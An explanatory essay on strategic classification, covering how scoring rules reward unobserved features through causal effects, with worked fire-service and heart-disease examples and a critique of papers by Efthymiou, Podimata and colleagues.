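# Why people work on features a classifier does not observe: effort, causal graphs and scoring by proxies

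## How a scoring rule can reward something it does not measure

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who can change the information the decisions are based on. When a bank scores loan applicants, a university ranks candidates, or an insurer sets premiums from claims records, the people being assessed have some idea of what raises the score and some power to raise it. The subject belongs to game theory and the economics of incentives, though computer scientists have written much of the recent work.

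In this literature, an agent is a person subject to a decision, and the evaluator (also called the principal, learner or decision-maker) is whoever sets the rule for making it. The evaluator works from observed features, such as a test score or a blood-sugar reading. Much of what the evaluator would like to know is missing from the data, such as how long a student studied, what a patient eats or how carefully someone drives. A scoring rule can put no weight on these unobserved features, but people may still work on them. Unobserved features often cause observed ones, and for someone who cares only about the decision, changing the cause is sometimes the easiest way to change the measurement.

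### A game in two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the version of the game that most later papers start from. The evaluator first publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects agents. The agents know the rule and then decide whether to change their features, and any change has a cost. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy before the other responds. An agent's best response is the change that gets the desired decision at the lowest cost or, in models where agents have a fixed budget of effort, the change that gets the highest score within that budget. The paper values acceptance at +1 and rejection at −1, so a rejected agent gains 2 by getting accepted and will change its features whenever it can reach an acceptable set of them at a cost of less than 2.

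The paper's opening example is school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might count books when it scores applicants. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the rule can go from 50 books to 100 for only the price of the extra books, even if nobody reads them.

In this model, the evaluator does well when the rule, applied to the features after the change, agrees with the correct classification of the features before it. The model assumes that nothing an agent does can make that agent better qualified, so parents who buy fifty books and read them aloud every night count the same as parents who leave the books in the attic. Every response is therefore gaming, a rise in the score without any improvement in the outcome that the score is meant to predict. The assumption suits the problem that Hardt and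 colleagues wanted to solve, which was how to keep a classifier accurate when people manipulate it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, classifies such work as "robustness" and treats it separately from work on improvement.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, objected that some responses are what an evaluator hopes for, such as a student learning the material for a test. A rule that no behaviour could influence would be safe from gaming, but it could not encourage the student to study. In their model, the evaluator sees only features, never the effort that produced them, so the only way to encourage studying is to reward features that studying affects.

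Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement from gaming by comparing the average true outcome in the population before anyone responds to the classifier with the average after everyone has responded. If the average goes up, the classifier incentivizes improvement; otherwise it incentivizes gaming. A classifier that nobody responds to therefore counts as incentivizing gaming, and one that leads most people to cheat and a few to study hard can count as incentivizing improvement if the average rises. Miller and colleagues also give a version for individuals with particular features. For a single agent, a simpler working definition is that an improvement raises the true outcome as well as the score.

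They illustrate the difference between gaming and improving with a software company that looks at job applicants' contributions to open-source projects. If skilled programmers contribute more but learn nothing by it, an applicant who piles up contributions to impress the company is gaming. If contributing is how people become skilled, the same applicant is improving. The company could see the same correlation in both cases, whether skill leads to contributions or contributions lead to skill.

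### Effort that carries over

A causal graph has a point for each feature and an arrow from each cause to its effect, with a number on the arrow for the size of the effect. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) builds such a graph into the agent's decision. Its linear classifier multiplies each feature by its direct weight, adds up the results, and accepts anyone whose total reaches a threshold. An unobserved feature has a direct weight of zero. Effort is a direct change to one feature, which then carries over along the arrows to others. The graph has no loops, and its effects are linear, so a one-unit change in a feature has the same effect downstream whatever the starting point.

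Suppose a fire service admits recruits based only on a timed run. Feature 1 is training, feature 2 is stamina and feature 3 is the result of the run, which has a direct weight of 1. The numbers are invented. Each unit of training adds 0.5 to stamina, and each unit of stamina adds 0.4 to the result. Each unit of training also adds 0.2 to the result by improving running technique.

So an extra unit of training improves the result in two ways. It adds 0.2 through better technique, and it raises stamina by half a unit, which adds another 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The result and the score both rise by 0.4. A recruit who is two points short of the threshold can therefore get in with five units of training, even if the fire service never finds out that she trained.

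The 0.4 is the total contribution of training, meaning how much the score rises per unit of effort, counting every causal path to an observed feature. In general, each path contributes the product of the effects along it and the direct weight at its end. The total contribution is the sum of these products, plus the feature's own direct weight if it has one. This arithmetic is much older than strategic classification. *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019), a paper on causal statistics, uses the same products and sums and cites work by Wright from 1934. Statisticians call the number on a single arrow the direct effect and the sum over the longer paths the indirect effect; in the example both happen to be 0.2. A direct weight differs from both because it is part of the classifier and the evaluator can choose it.

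With more features it is easier to let matrices do the counting. Let *A* be a grid with a row for each cause and a column for each effect, holding the numbers on the arrows. *A* then covers all paths one arrow long. Multiplying *A* by itself takes the effect of each feature on every possible intermediate, times that intermediate's effect on the final feature, and adds up the results, so *A*² covers paths two arrows long, *A*³ covers three, and so on until the paths run out, as they must in a graph without loops. Efthymiou and colleagues call the sum

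*C* = *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

the contribution matrix. The identity matrix *I* is there because a unit of effort on a feature raises that feature itself by one unit. If *h* is the list of direct weights, then *Ch* is the list of total contributions. For the fire service the sum stops at *A*², and the rows of *C* fill the middle three columns below.

| One unit of effort on | Change in training | Change in stamina | Change in result | Direct weight | Total contribution |
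|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Stamina (2) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Result (3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) reuses this matrix with rows and columns swapped. Its printed definition adds the weights along a path, whereas the earlier paper multiplies them. This is presumably a slip, because adding would value the route through stamina at 0.9, when half a unit of stamina can bring only 0.2.

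A feature with zero weight can therefore still carry an incentive, but whether it does, and how large the incentive is, depends on the numbers. If hard training left recruits so sore that its separate effect on the run was −0.2 instead of 0.2, the two paths would cancel and training would add nothing to the score, even though arrows still led from it to the scored result. An unobserved feature that affects several scored features can raise the score through each of them, and its total contribution can exceed the direct weight on any one. If the fire service also scored a strength test with a direct weight of 1, and a unit of training added 0.7 to that result, each unit of training would add 1.1 points across the two tests, more than the weight on either.

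The recruit's choice depends on what each kind of effort costs as well as how much it contributes. She can also improve the result directly, say by buying faster shoes, and each unit of effort spent this way adds a full point. Suppose costs are linear, meaning that each further unit of effort on a feature costs the same as the last. Then she prefers training to shoes only if a unit of effort on training costs less than 0.4 times as much as a unit of effort on shoes.

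The model of Efthymiou and colleagues also assumes that effort adds to a feature and leaves the causal arrows into it intact, so a recruit who trains and sleeps in an altitude tent gains stamina from both. If stamina were instead held at its old level, training could affect the result only through technique, and the gain would be 0.2. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) defines this smaller quantity as a controlled total effect, which excludes every path through the features held fixed.

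Miller and colleagues use the other convention, in which agents set the features they change to new values. They still find an incentive to work on a feature that the classifier does not use, but it comes from the costs of changing features. In their example, a feature X raises the true outcome, the outcome raises a second feature Z, and only Z counts towards the score. The agent gets credit only for the direct change to Z, but still raises X whenever changing X and Z together costs less than changing Z alone. With one set of costs that fits their formulas, the best response raises Z by 1.25 and X by 0.75, and the true outcome also rises by 0.75. If the sign of the interaction between the two costs is reversed, the agent lowers X and makes the outcome worse. An agent can therefore have a reason to work on a feature with zero weight either because the effort also improves something the evaluator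 scores or because it reduces the cost of changing the scored feature.

### Observed, causal and desirable features

Whether a feature is observed depends on what data the evaluator has. If the fire service gave every applicant a fitness watch, training would become an observed feature, but that change alone would not make anyone fitter.

A feature is causal if changing it changes the true outcome. Training is causal because it makes people better able to carry a hose up a staircase, while a faster time is non-causal because better shoes can produce one without improving that ability. The time is the only feature observed in this example, but scoring people on it can still lead them to improve. For this reason, Miller and colleagues warn against judging a classifier by whether it relies on non-causal features. Podimata calls any non-causal feature a "proxy". In its more ordinary sense, the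 word describes an observed feature's role in the score, which is to stand in for something the evaluator cares about but cannot measure, as an exam mark stands in for learning.

A feature is desirable if the evaluator would like agents to work on it, whether that means raising or lowering its value. Efthymiou and colleagues count alcohol consumption as desirable because a doctor would like patients to change it. They also point out that a causal feature can be undesirable to change directly. Cholesterol affects the risk of heart disease, so lowering it with drugs is a real improvement, but a doctor may prefer that patients start with their diet. The later paper by Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata has a commercial example. A clickbait title may make a video more appealing to click on, which is a real change in the outcome that a video platform predicts, but a platform full of such titles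 may lose the respect of its advertisers. In that paper, an outside stakeholder, who might represent a regulator, decides which features are desirable, and the evaluator has to work within that choice.

A scoring rule can encourage undesirable behavior even when no one is trying to trick it. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks on child welfare risk assessments, which may count a family's past use of public services such as food stamps. Families who fear a high score then have a reason to avoid help they need.

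*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) includes unobserved causes of the outcome in its model and concludes that agents have an incentive to change only the observed features. This conclusion differs from that of the fire-service example because agents in the paper's model can change only observed features. The unobserved causes stay fixed, though they may be correlated with observed features or even cause them.

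That is the right way to treat circumstances such as age or a childhood in a poor district, which matter to an evaluator mainly because they can distort causal estimates, but not studying or careful driving. A feature's total contribution is the return on effort put into it, so it motivates people only when effort can change the feature. The recruit's inherited lung capacity and her training may both improve her result in the timed run, and the fire service may see neither, but she can change only her training in response to the threshold.

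## A heart-disease score that ignores diet and exercise

A doctor can measure a patient's blood sugar, blood fats, blood pressure and weight at a single appointment, but it is harder to find out how the patient lives. Efthymiou and colleagues point out that people under-report how much they drink, and that some lie about smoking to avoid paying more for insurance. In their paper's main example, a clinician therefore scores patients' heart-disease risk on measured conditions alone, and patients who want to be classed as low-risk decide where to put their effort.

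Four of the example's eight features are habits: alcohol, diet, physical activity and smoking. The other four are conditions: diabetes, hyperlipidaemia (too much fat in the blood), hypertension (high blood pressure) and obesity. The example omits age and ethnicity because patients cannot change them. Every feature runs from 0 (least healthy) to 1 (healthiest), so effort on alcohol means drinking less, and a smoking value of 1 means not smoking.

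The habits are the desirable features, even though their direct weight is zero. The conditions are "undesirable" only by comparison. All eight features causally affect heart disease, so nobody in this example is gaming the score, and the doctor cares only about which kind of improvement patients choose.

In the causal graph, every arrow runs from a habit to a condition, so every causal path is one arrow long and the contribution matrix is *I* + *A*. A habit affects the score only through the scored conditions it points to, and a condition affects it only through its own weight.

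The weights on the arrows come from *Constructing Causal Pathways for Premature Cardiovascular Disease Mortality* (Hasani, Musa and colleagues, 2024), a survey of medical experts. The experts rated from 1 to 7 how likely each link was to be causal, and the survey used the Fuzzy Delphi Method to combine their ratings into one score per link. Efthymiou and colleagues kept the links that scored above 0.5 and rescaled their scores so that 0.5 became 0 and 1 stayed 1. The arrow from diet to diabetes, for example, has a weight of 0.84, rescaled from a score of 0.92.

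They then consider four scores, each with a direct weight of 1 on a single condition and 0 on everything else. The table gives the total contribution of each kind of effort under each score. Because the direct weight is 1, the numbers in the first four rows match those on the arrows.

| One unit of effort on | Diabetes score | Blood-fat score | Blood-pressure score | Obesity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
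| Alcohol | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Diet | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Activity | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Smoking | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0 |
| The scored condition itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other conditions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patients in this version know both the score and the graph. Uncertainty about the score changes what they do, but the source of the incentive is easiest to see without it.

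### The cheapest way to pass

Suppose a patient is α points short of the threshold. Each feature has a total contribution *z* and a unit cost *c*, and she puts effort *e* into it. She needs the products *z* × *e* to add up to at least α, and she wants to achieve this at the lowest total cost.

With linear costs, each point gained through a feature costs *c*/*z*. If she splits her effort between two features with different costs per point, she can lower her total cost by moving all of it to the one with the lower cost per point. So her best response is to do α/*z* units of the feature with the highest contribution per unit cost, *z*/*c*, and none of the others. She is indifferent between features only if they tie for the highest *z*/*c*.

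If a unit of effort is equally hard for her wherever she applies it, she puts none into her diet or any other habit. Under the diabetes score, each point takes 1 unit of effort if she treats the diabetes directly and 1/0.84, or about 1.19, units if she improves her diet. She also neglects her habits under the other three scores, because no arrow in the graph has a weight above 0.86, while a unit of direct treatment always contributes 1.

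With convex costs, she spreads her effort. Efthymiou and colleagues use a family of cost functions in which the patient adds up *c* × *e*ᵖ over all features, with *p* greater than 1, and takes the *p*-th root of the total. The root makes no difference to which plan is cheapest, so it can be ignored here. A small extra amount of effort on a feature then costs *p* × *c* × *e*ᵖ⁻¹ per unit, and dividing by *z* gives the cost of an extra point through that feature. At the best response this has to be the same for every feature she works on, since otherwise she could save by shifting a little effort from one to another. It follows that

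*e* is proportional to (*z*/*c*)^(1/(*p*−1)).

She now puts some effort into every feature with a positive contribution, because the burden of a little extra effort starts from zero. The first short walk is so easy that she takes it even if treatment does more per unit of effort.

The simplest case is *p* = 2, or quadratic costs, where effort is proportional to *z*/*c*. Suppose all unit costs are equal and the patient is 1 point short under the diabetes score. This is the largest possible shortfall, from the bottom of the diabetes scale to the top, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The squares of the contributions add up to 0.10² + 0.84² + 0.82² + 0.52² + 1² = 2.658, and dividing each contribution by this total gives the effort that makes up the shortfall exactly.

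| Effort on | Total contribution | Effort | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Diet | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Activity | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Smoking | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Diabetes directly | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Treating the diabetes is still the largest single item, but the patient gets 62% of her points from habits that the clinician never sees. Spreading her effort makes the improvement much easier for her, since the squares of her efforts add up to 0.38, compared with 1 if she had relied on direct treatment alone. A patient with half the shortfall would do half as much of everything, so the mix stays the same.

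The mix also stays the same if there is no threshold and she wants the highest score after subtracting her costs. A later paper on fairness by Efthymiou and colleagues models the agent's choice this way, with a quadratic cost. Doubling all the weights would then double her effort, whereas it would halve the effort needed by a patient with a fixed shortfall.

### Measuring the share that goes to habits

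Efthymiou and colleagues compare scores by the desirability share β, which is the length of a patient's effort on desirable features divided by the length of all the patient's effort. Length here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squares. In the example, the four habit efforts have a length of 0.48 and all five efforts together have a length of 0.61, so β is about 0.79.

β is the length of the effort on habits divided by the length of the total effort. The squares of the lengths add up, so when the efforts on habits and conditions are equally long, β is the square root of a half, or about 0.71. Efthymiou and colleagues describe a β above 0.5 as more than half of the total magnitude of effort going to desirable features, but at a β of 0.5 the effort on habits is only 0.58 times as long as the effort on conditions. This mistake doesn't overturn their result, because with equal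 quadratic costs β is above 0.71 for all four scores: about 0.79 for diabetes, 0.78 for blood fats, 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.80 for obesity. The margins are smaller than a benchmark of 0.5 would suggest.

β² is more intuitive when costs are quadratic and equal, as they are here. The points gained from a feature are then proportional to the square of its contribution, so β² is the share of the points that comes from habits, which is 62%. Adding up the units of effort gives a different answer, with about 70% going to habits. The answers differ because Euclidean length counts effort for less when it is spread out, so four efforts of 0.5 have the same length as a single effort of 1.

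### Why do the habits do so well?

Efthymiou and colleagues explain their result by pointing out that each habit affects several conditions at once. A patient who eats better lowers her blood sugar, blood fats, blood pressure and weight together, so she gains more from improving her diet than from treating any one of them.

That is a good argument for a score that uses several conditions, but each of the paper's four scores uses only one. Under the diabetes score, a patient gains nothing from a better diet's effect on her blood pressure. Only the single arrow of 0.84 counts, and it is smaller than the 1 she gets from direct treatment, so she puts no effort into habits when costs are linear.

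With a single-condition score, the result depends on several habits affecting the same condition and on a cost function under which doing a little of each takes little effort. If diet were the only habit in the graph, β under the diabetes score would be 0.64, less than an equal split. Adding activity raises it to 0.76, and adding smoking and alcohol raises it to 0.79. Separate treatments have the opposite effect. If the graph had two for diabetes, say tablets and injections, each with a contribution of 1, β would fall to 0.67. Whoever draws the graph has to decide whether "diet" is one feature or three, and this decision changes the result even if the patients are the same.

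The shape of the cost function matters just as much. The next table changes only the exponent *p*, keeping the diabetes score and equal unit costs.

| Exponent *p* | β under the diabetes score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 1 (linear) | 0 |

The effort is split about equally at *p* = 1.5, and below that most of it goes into treating the diabetes. Efthymiou and colleagues run their numerical experiments with *p* = 2, a common choice that makes the algebra easy. They have no evidence on how quickly further change gets harder for a patient, and the rate could well differ between habits. Each additional hour of weekly exercise is probably harder to fit in than the last, but for some smokers stopping altogether may be easier than cutting down by half.

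If each of the four conditions instead has a direct weight of 1/4, a unit of effort on diet contributes (0.84 + 0.84 + 0.84 + 0.86)/4 = 0.845, almost the same as before. Activity contributes 0.82, smoking 0.43 and alcohol 0.375. But a unit of effort on any one condition now contributes only 0.25, because a drug for diabetes does nothing for the other three quarters of the score. The paper's explanation now applies in full. Even with linear costs, the patient puts all her effort into her diet. If the habits all cost the same, treatment is better only once a unit of effort on a habit costs about 3.4 times as much as a unit on a condition. If only the cost of diet rose, she would soon switch to exercise, which contributes nearly as much.

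With equal quadratic costs, β rises to 0.93 under this score, and habits account for 87% of the points. Measured in units of effort, the habits' share rises only from 70% to 71%. The patient still makes a fair amount of direct effort, but she divides it among four conditions, where it earns her few points.

The weights do not have to be equal for this to work. If they add up to 1, diet contributes between 0.84 and 0.86 however they are divided, because its four arrows are nearly the same size. So if costs are linear and equal per unit, improving diet is a better use of effort than direct treatment as long as no single condition has more than about 84% of the weight. For example, putting 80% of the weight on diabetes and 20% on blood pressure is enough to shift all of the patient's effort from treating her diabetes to improving her diet.

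Efthymiou and colleagues say that their insights extend to other scores based on the four conditions, because any such score is a weighted combination of the four they study. The contributions do combine in this way, but the best responses don't. With linear costs, people put all their effort into habits under an equal mixture of the four scores, but none under any one of the scores alone. With quadratic costs, the mixture has a higher β than any of the four.

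### Choosing the weights

A clinician designing a score would start with a target for β and ask which weights achieve it. With linear costs, if some desirable feature has a higher contribution per unit cost than every undesirable one, all of the patient's effort is desirable and she meets any target. If an undesirable feature has the highest ratio, none of her effort is desirable.

For quadratic costs with equal unit costs, effort is proportional to contribution, so β depends only on two lengths: that of the contributions of the desirable features, *L*, and that of the contributions of the undesirable features, *M*. The target requires *L*² to be at least β² times (*L*² + *M*²). Rearranging gives

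*L* ≥ *M* × β/√(1 − β²).

Other exponents and costs require replacing each contribution with (*z*/*c*)^(1/(*p*−1)) before taking the lengths. To meet a target of 0.71, the ratio of the habits' length to the conditions' length must be at least 1. A target of 0.8 requires a ratio of at least 1.33, and 0.9 requires about 2.1. The single-condition scores have ratios of 1.23 for blood fats, 1.29 for diabetes, 1.35 for obesity and 1.58 for blood pressure, so only obesity and blood pressure meet 0.8, and none meets 0.9. The equal-weight score meets 0.9 with a ratio of 2.62. It is very nearly the best possible score on these four conditions, since no weights get β above about 0.935. A clinician who wants a higher β would have to measure another condition or find a way to observe the habits.

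Most clinicians would also want the score to predict heart disease, so they would look for the most accurate score among those that meet the target. This is easier if the set of scores that meet the target is convex, meaning that any mixture of two scores in the set is also in the set. Standard optimization methods can then reliably find the most accurate one. Without convexity, they may settle on a score that is more accurate than similar scores but far from the best. Efthymiou and colleagues note that such problems are typically NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

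They show with a small counterexample that the set of suitable scores is not always convex. It has two desirable features, say diet and exercise, and one undesirable feature, say a drug, all with equal quadratic costs. The target is an equal split, β = 0.71. Under one score, exercise and the drug each contribute 1 and diet contributes nothing. Under another, diet and the drug each contribute 1 and exercise contributes nothing. Both scores just meet the target. If the clinician averages them, the drug still contributes 1, but diet and exercise contribute only 0.5 each. Their combined length drops from 1 to 0.71, so β falls to 0.58, below the target.

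With linear costs, the failure is more abrupt. In the second example, two desirable features contribute 4 and 7 to the score, and two undesirable ones contribute 3 and 6. The patient puts all her effort into the desirable feature that contributes 7. If another score swaps the 4 and the 7, she puts it all into the other desirable feature. But under the average of the two scores, each desirable feature contributes only 5.5, so she puts all her effort into the undesirable feature that contributes 6.

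In both examples, the scores being mixed reward different desirable features and the same undesirable one. The heart-disease graph is nearly the reverse, since diet and activity contribute about the same under every score, while the direct weight moves from one condition to another. Mixing scores therefore tends to help. With equal quadratic costs and non-negative weights on the four conditions only, the suitable scores form a convex set for any target β of about 0.61 or higher. Let *B* be the matrix of arrow weights from habits to conditions, *h* the list of weights on the conditions, and *k* = β/√(1 − β²). A score is suitable if the length of *Bh* is at least *k* times the length of *h*. The non-negative weights that meet this condition form a convex set as long as only one eigenvalue of *B*ᵀ*B* is larger than *k*². The largest eigenvalue here is about 6.91 and the other three add up to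 about 0.59, so this holds once *k*² reaches 0.59. The difficulty that Efthymiou and colleagues prove doesn't arise in their own example for any target a doctor is likely to set. With only four weights to choose, a clinician could also try a fine grid of values.

Larger problems are always tractable when only one feature is desirable, because the set of suitable scores is then convex for every *p* from 1 to 3. The condition compares that feature's contribution, which is linear in the weights, with a combined size of all the other contributions, which is a convex function of the weights. If two scores meet the target, any mixture of them does too, because its desirable contribution is exactly the average of theirs and the combined size of its undesirable contributions is at most the average. Convexity failed in the counterexample because there were two desirable contributions, whose combined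 length can shrink when scores are mixed.

The authors argue that focusing on one feature is realistic, because an evaluator may care most about something that people have neglected, and a single goal is easier for agents to follow. This focus suits heart disease poorly. If diet is the only desirable feature, exercising and quitting smoking count as undesirable effort, and under the equal-weight score with quadratic costs β drops from 0.93 to 0.60 although the patient's behavior is unchanged. A clinician who relied on β might reject a good score because it also gets people to exercise.

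Their other suggestion is to cap the combined contribution of the undesirable features, which gives a convex set for the same range of *p* however many desirable features there are. They present this as a way to limit undesirable effort, although it cannot guarantee a particular β. The limit only works if the scale of the score is fixed. Halving every weight halves the undesirable contributions, but a patient with the same shortfall in points then has to make twice as much effort of every kind. The cap makes more sense if the weights must add up to 1. The undesirable contributions in this graph are the direct weights, so with quadratic costs a tight cap forces the clinician to spread the weight over several conditions, which favours the habits.

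### Agreement is not the size of an effect

All of these results depend on treating the numbers on the arrows as effect sizes, and there is little reason to do so. The experts rated how likely each link was to be causal, not how large its effect was. If almost all of them agreed that a habit had a tiny effect, its arrow would still get a weight close to 1. The 0.84 between diet and diabetes reflects strong agreement that diet matters, but the model uses it as if going from the worst diet to the best took a patient 84% of the way up the diabetes scale.

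If the effect along every arrow were half as large, β under the diabetes score with quadratic costs would fall from 0.79 to 0.54, and most of the effort would go into treatment. Under the equal-weight score, β would fall from 0.93 to 0.79. Diet would still contribute 0.42, compared with 0.25 for each condition, so the patient would choose it even with linear costs. The case for a score based on several conditions therefore depends much less on the size of the effects than the case for any of the four scores in the paper.

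The survey also cannot produce a negative arrow, because it measures agreement that a link is causal, not whether the effect is positive or negative. The graph has no arrow from smoking to obesity, so under the obesity score a patient gains nothing by quitting. But people who quit smoking often gain weight. With a negative arrow, the obesity score would give smokers a reason to keep smoking, and a clinician who relied on the published graph would not anticipate this.

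Some of the missing arrows would increase the habits' effect on the score. Obesity is a well-known cause of diabetes, but the graph has no arrow between them. If it had one with a weight of only 0.2, diet would affect diabetes both directly and through obesity, and its total contribution under the diabetes score would be 0.84 + 0.86 × 0.2, or about 1.01. Direct treatment contributes 1, so with linear costs and equal unit costs the patient would switch from treating her diabetes to changing her diet.

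Efthymiou and colleagues assume equal unit costs for convenience. Because every feature runs from 0 to 1, this means that going from the worst possible diet to the best is as hard as bringing diabetes from its worst value to its best with treatment, or as giving up smoking completely. This must be wrong for many patients, since taking a tablet every morning is much easier than running. With quadratic costs, the habits lose their majority once their unit cost is about 1.3 times that of treatment under the diabetes score, or about 2.6 times under the equal-weight score. The model also puts no limit on effort, so a patient who already has the best possible diet can still gain points by improving it.

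The experiments involved no patients. They assume how hard it is for a patient to make each change and compute what that patient would do, so they can't show how hard those changes really are. Field trials that paid people for lowering their cholesterol come closer to testing that.

Costs also differ between patients. Someone who works nights and lives far from a decent supermarket may find every habit twice as costly to change. With quadratic costs, her β under the diabetes score would be 0.54, compared with 0.79 for a patient with equal costs. The equal-weight score narrows the gap to 0.79 against 0.93.

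The later paper by Efthymiou and colleagues takes up this problem for two groups that differ in how hard it is for them to change their features. Its outside stakeholder can treat some features as more desirable than others, so that quitting smoking could count for more than drinking less. The stakeholder also decides how to measure the gap between the groups in the desirable effort that a rule encourages. The evaluator then chooses how large a gap to tolerate and looks for the best rule within that limit. In experiments with the ADULT dataset, split by age, country and education, the limit reduced the evaluator's performance most when the groups differed on the features that the stakeholder wanted people to work on.

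The heart-disease example suggests why. If patients maximize their score minus a quadratic penalty for effort, a patient whose penalty is twice as large does half as much of each habit, whatever the weights are. The gap between the two patients is then proportional to how strongly the score encourages the habits. A clinician who can only adjust the weights on the four conditions can shrink that gap only by encouraging both patients less. Making the habits easier for the patient who struggles would shrink the gap without discouraging either patient, but no choice of weights can do that.

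## The same heart-disease score when patients are unsure how it works

The patient in the last section knew how many points each condition was worth and how far each habit would move it. Real patients rarely know either. Efthymiou and colleagues replace this knowledge with beliefs in the second half of their paper. The patient's belief about each number is a normal (bell-curve) distribution centered on her best guess, and its standard deviation σ measures how unsure she is. She still knows which habits affect which conditions and how many points short she is. Since she can no longer be certain of passing, she looks for the easiest plan that gives her at least a 1 − δ probability of passing, where δ is the risk of failure she will accept.

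### Leaving a margin for safety

Suppose she is unsure about the weights or about the causal effects, but not both. Her gain in points is the sum of each effort times its total contribution, so it follows a normal distribution too. Call its mean *G* and its standard deviation *S*. She passes if the gain is at least α, which happens with probability Φ((*G* − α)/*S*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If this has to be at least 1 − δ, then

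*G* − *kS* ≥ α, with *k* = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, turns a probability back into a value of *x*. The expected gain must therefore cover the shortfall plus a safety margin of *k* standard deviations. A patient who wants a 95% chance needs *k* = 1.645, and one who wants 99% needs 2.33. At δ = 0.5 the margin is zero, and the patient acts on her best guess as if it were certain.

With full information, enough effort always gets her past the threshold, but here it may not. Doubling every effort doubles both *G* and *S*, so their ratio stays the same. Let *r* be the highest ratio of *G* to *S* that any plan offers. If *r* is no larger than *k*, the margin is at least as large as the expected gain however hard she works, so she can reach her target only if δ > Φ(−*r*). The preprint by Efthymiou and colleagues prints Φ⁻¹(−*r*) here, which must be a misprint, because Φ⁻¹ accepts only probabilities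 and −*r* is negative.

### Why diet becomes the riskier choice

In their experiments, the patient knows the causal effects but is unsure about the weights. Her best guess puts a weight of 1 on one condition and 0 on the other three. She is equally unsure about all four weights, with independent errors. She knows that the habits have no weight of their own.

Treating one condition involves one uncertain weight, so its contribution has a variance of σ². Diet affects all four conditions, so its contribution depends on all four uncertain weights and has a variance of (0.84² + 0.84² + 0.84² + 0.86²)σ², or about 2.86σ². Diet was attractive under a score with several conditions because it affects all of them, but this also makes it risky when patients are unsure of the weights.

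The table shows how much effort she needs if she is one point short, wants a 95% chance and relies on a single kind of effort. It compares the belief that only diabetes counts with the belief that each condition has a weight of 1/4.

| Effort on one thing only | Variance | Diabetes belief, σ = 0 | Diabetes belief, σ = 0.2 | Equal-weights belief, σ = 0 | Equal-weights belief, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
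| Alcohol | 0.82σ² | 10 | Impossible | 2.67 | 13.1 |
| Diet | 2.86σ² | 1.19 | 3.52 | 1.18 | 3.46 |
| Activity | 2.69σ² | 1.22 | 3.57 | 1.22 | 3.57 |
| Smoking | 1.13σ² | 1.92 | 5.85 | 2.33 | 12.3 |
| Diabetes directly | σ² | 1 | 1.49 | 4 | Impossible |

For diet under the diabetes belief, the standard deviation is 0.2 × √2.86 = 0.338 per unit of effort. Subtracting the margin of 1.645 × 0.338 = 0.556 from the expected 0.84 points leaves 0.284 points per unit, so she needs 1/0.284 = 3.52 units. For treating the diabetes, subtracting the margin from the expected 1 point leaves 0.671, so she needs 1.49 units.

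With linear costs and equal unit costs, the patient puts all her effort into treatment whether or not she is unsure how the score works. But if her diet were easier to change, uncertainty could switch her choice from diet to treatment. When she is certain, she prefers diet if a unit of effort there costs less than 0.84 times as much as a unit of treatment. At σ = 0.2, it has to cost less than 0.42 times as much.

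With quadratic costs, the desirability share β measures the shift. The formula of Efthymiou and colleagues gives a β of about 0.59 for the diabetes belief at σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, down from 0.79. Effort on habits falls below effort on conditions once σ passes about 0.1.

The risk that drives this result is odd. The patient fears that a better diet will lower her blood pressure and that the clinician will mark her down for it. She expects blood pressure to have zero weight, but under a normal distribution around zero, the weight is negative half the time. To hedge against this, her best plan at σ = 0.2 includes drinking a little more and putting a small amount of direct effort into worsening her other three conditions. All three still improve overall, because the gains from diet, exercise and not smoking are larger.

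A patient who knows that better health never lowers her score does not have this fear. Each unit of diet then raises her score by at least 0.84 times the diabetes weight, whatever that weight is, and diet's other effects cannot lower it. At σ = 0.2, she needs at most 1.77 units of diet for a 95% chance, compared with 1.49 units of treatment. This ratio of diet to treatment is no higher than the 1.19 to 1 without uncertainty. The move away from habits in these experiments therefore depends heavily on patients believing that better health could lower their scores, which few of them would believe.

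### When every condition counts

The equal-weights belief gives a different result even with the same normal distributions. Diet is as risky as before, but its expected contribution is 0.845. The expected contribution of any one condition is only 0.25, less than its margin of 0.329, so treating one condition is never enough. Treating all four equally would work, because independent errors partly cancel, but it would take 11.7 units in total. Diet alone takes only 3.46 units, so it is her best plan when costs are linear.

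With quadratic costs, β stays close to 0.93 as σ rises to 0.2. Basing the score on several conditions therefore makes the incentive for habits less sensitive to patients' uncertainty, as well as to the shape of the cost function.

It does not protect the patient from failing. Because she is uncertain only about the four weights, *r* is the Euclidean length of her best-guess weights divided by σ. The length is 1 for the diabetes belief and 0.5 for equal weights. At δ = 0.05, no plan works once σ reaches 0.61 for the diabetes belief or 0.30 for equal weights. The comparison is a little unfair to equal weights, because an error of 0.2 is much larger relative to a weight of 0.25 than to a weight of 1.

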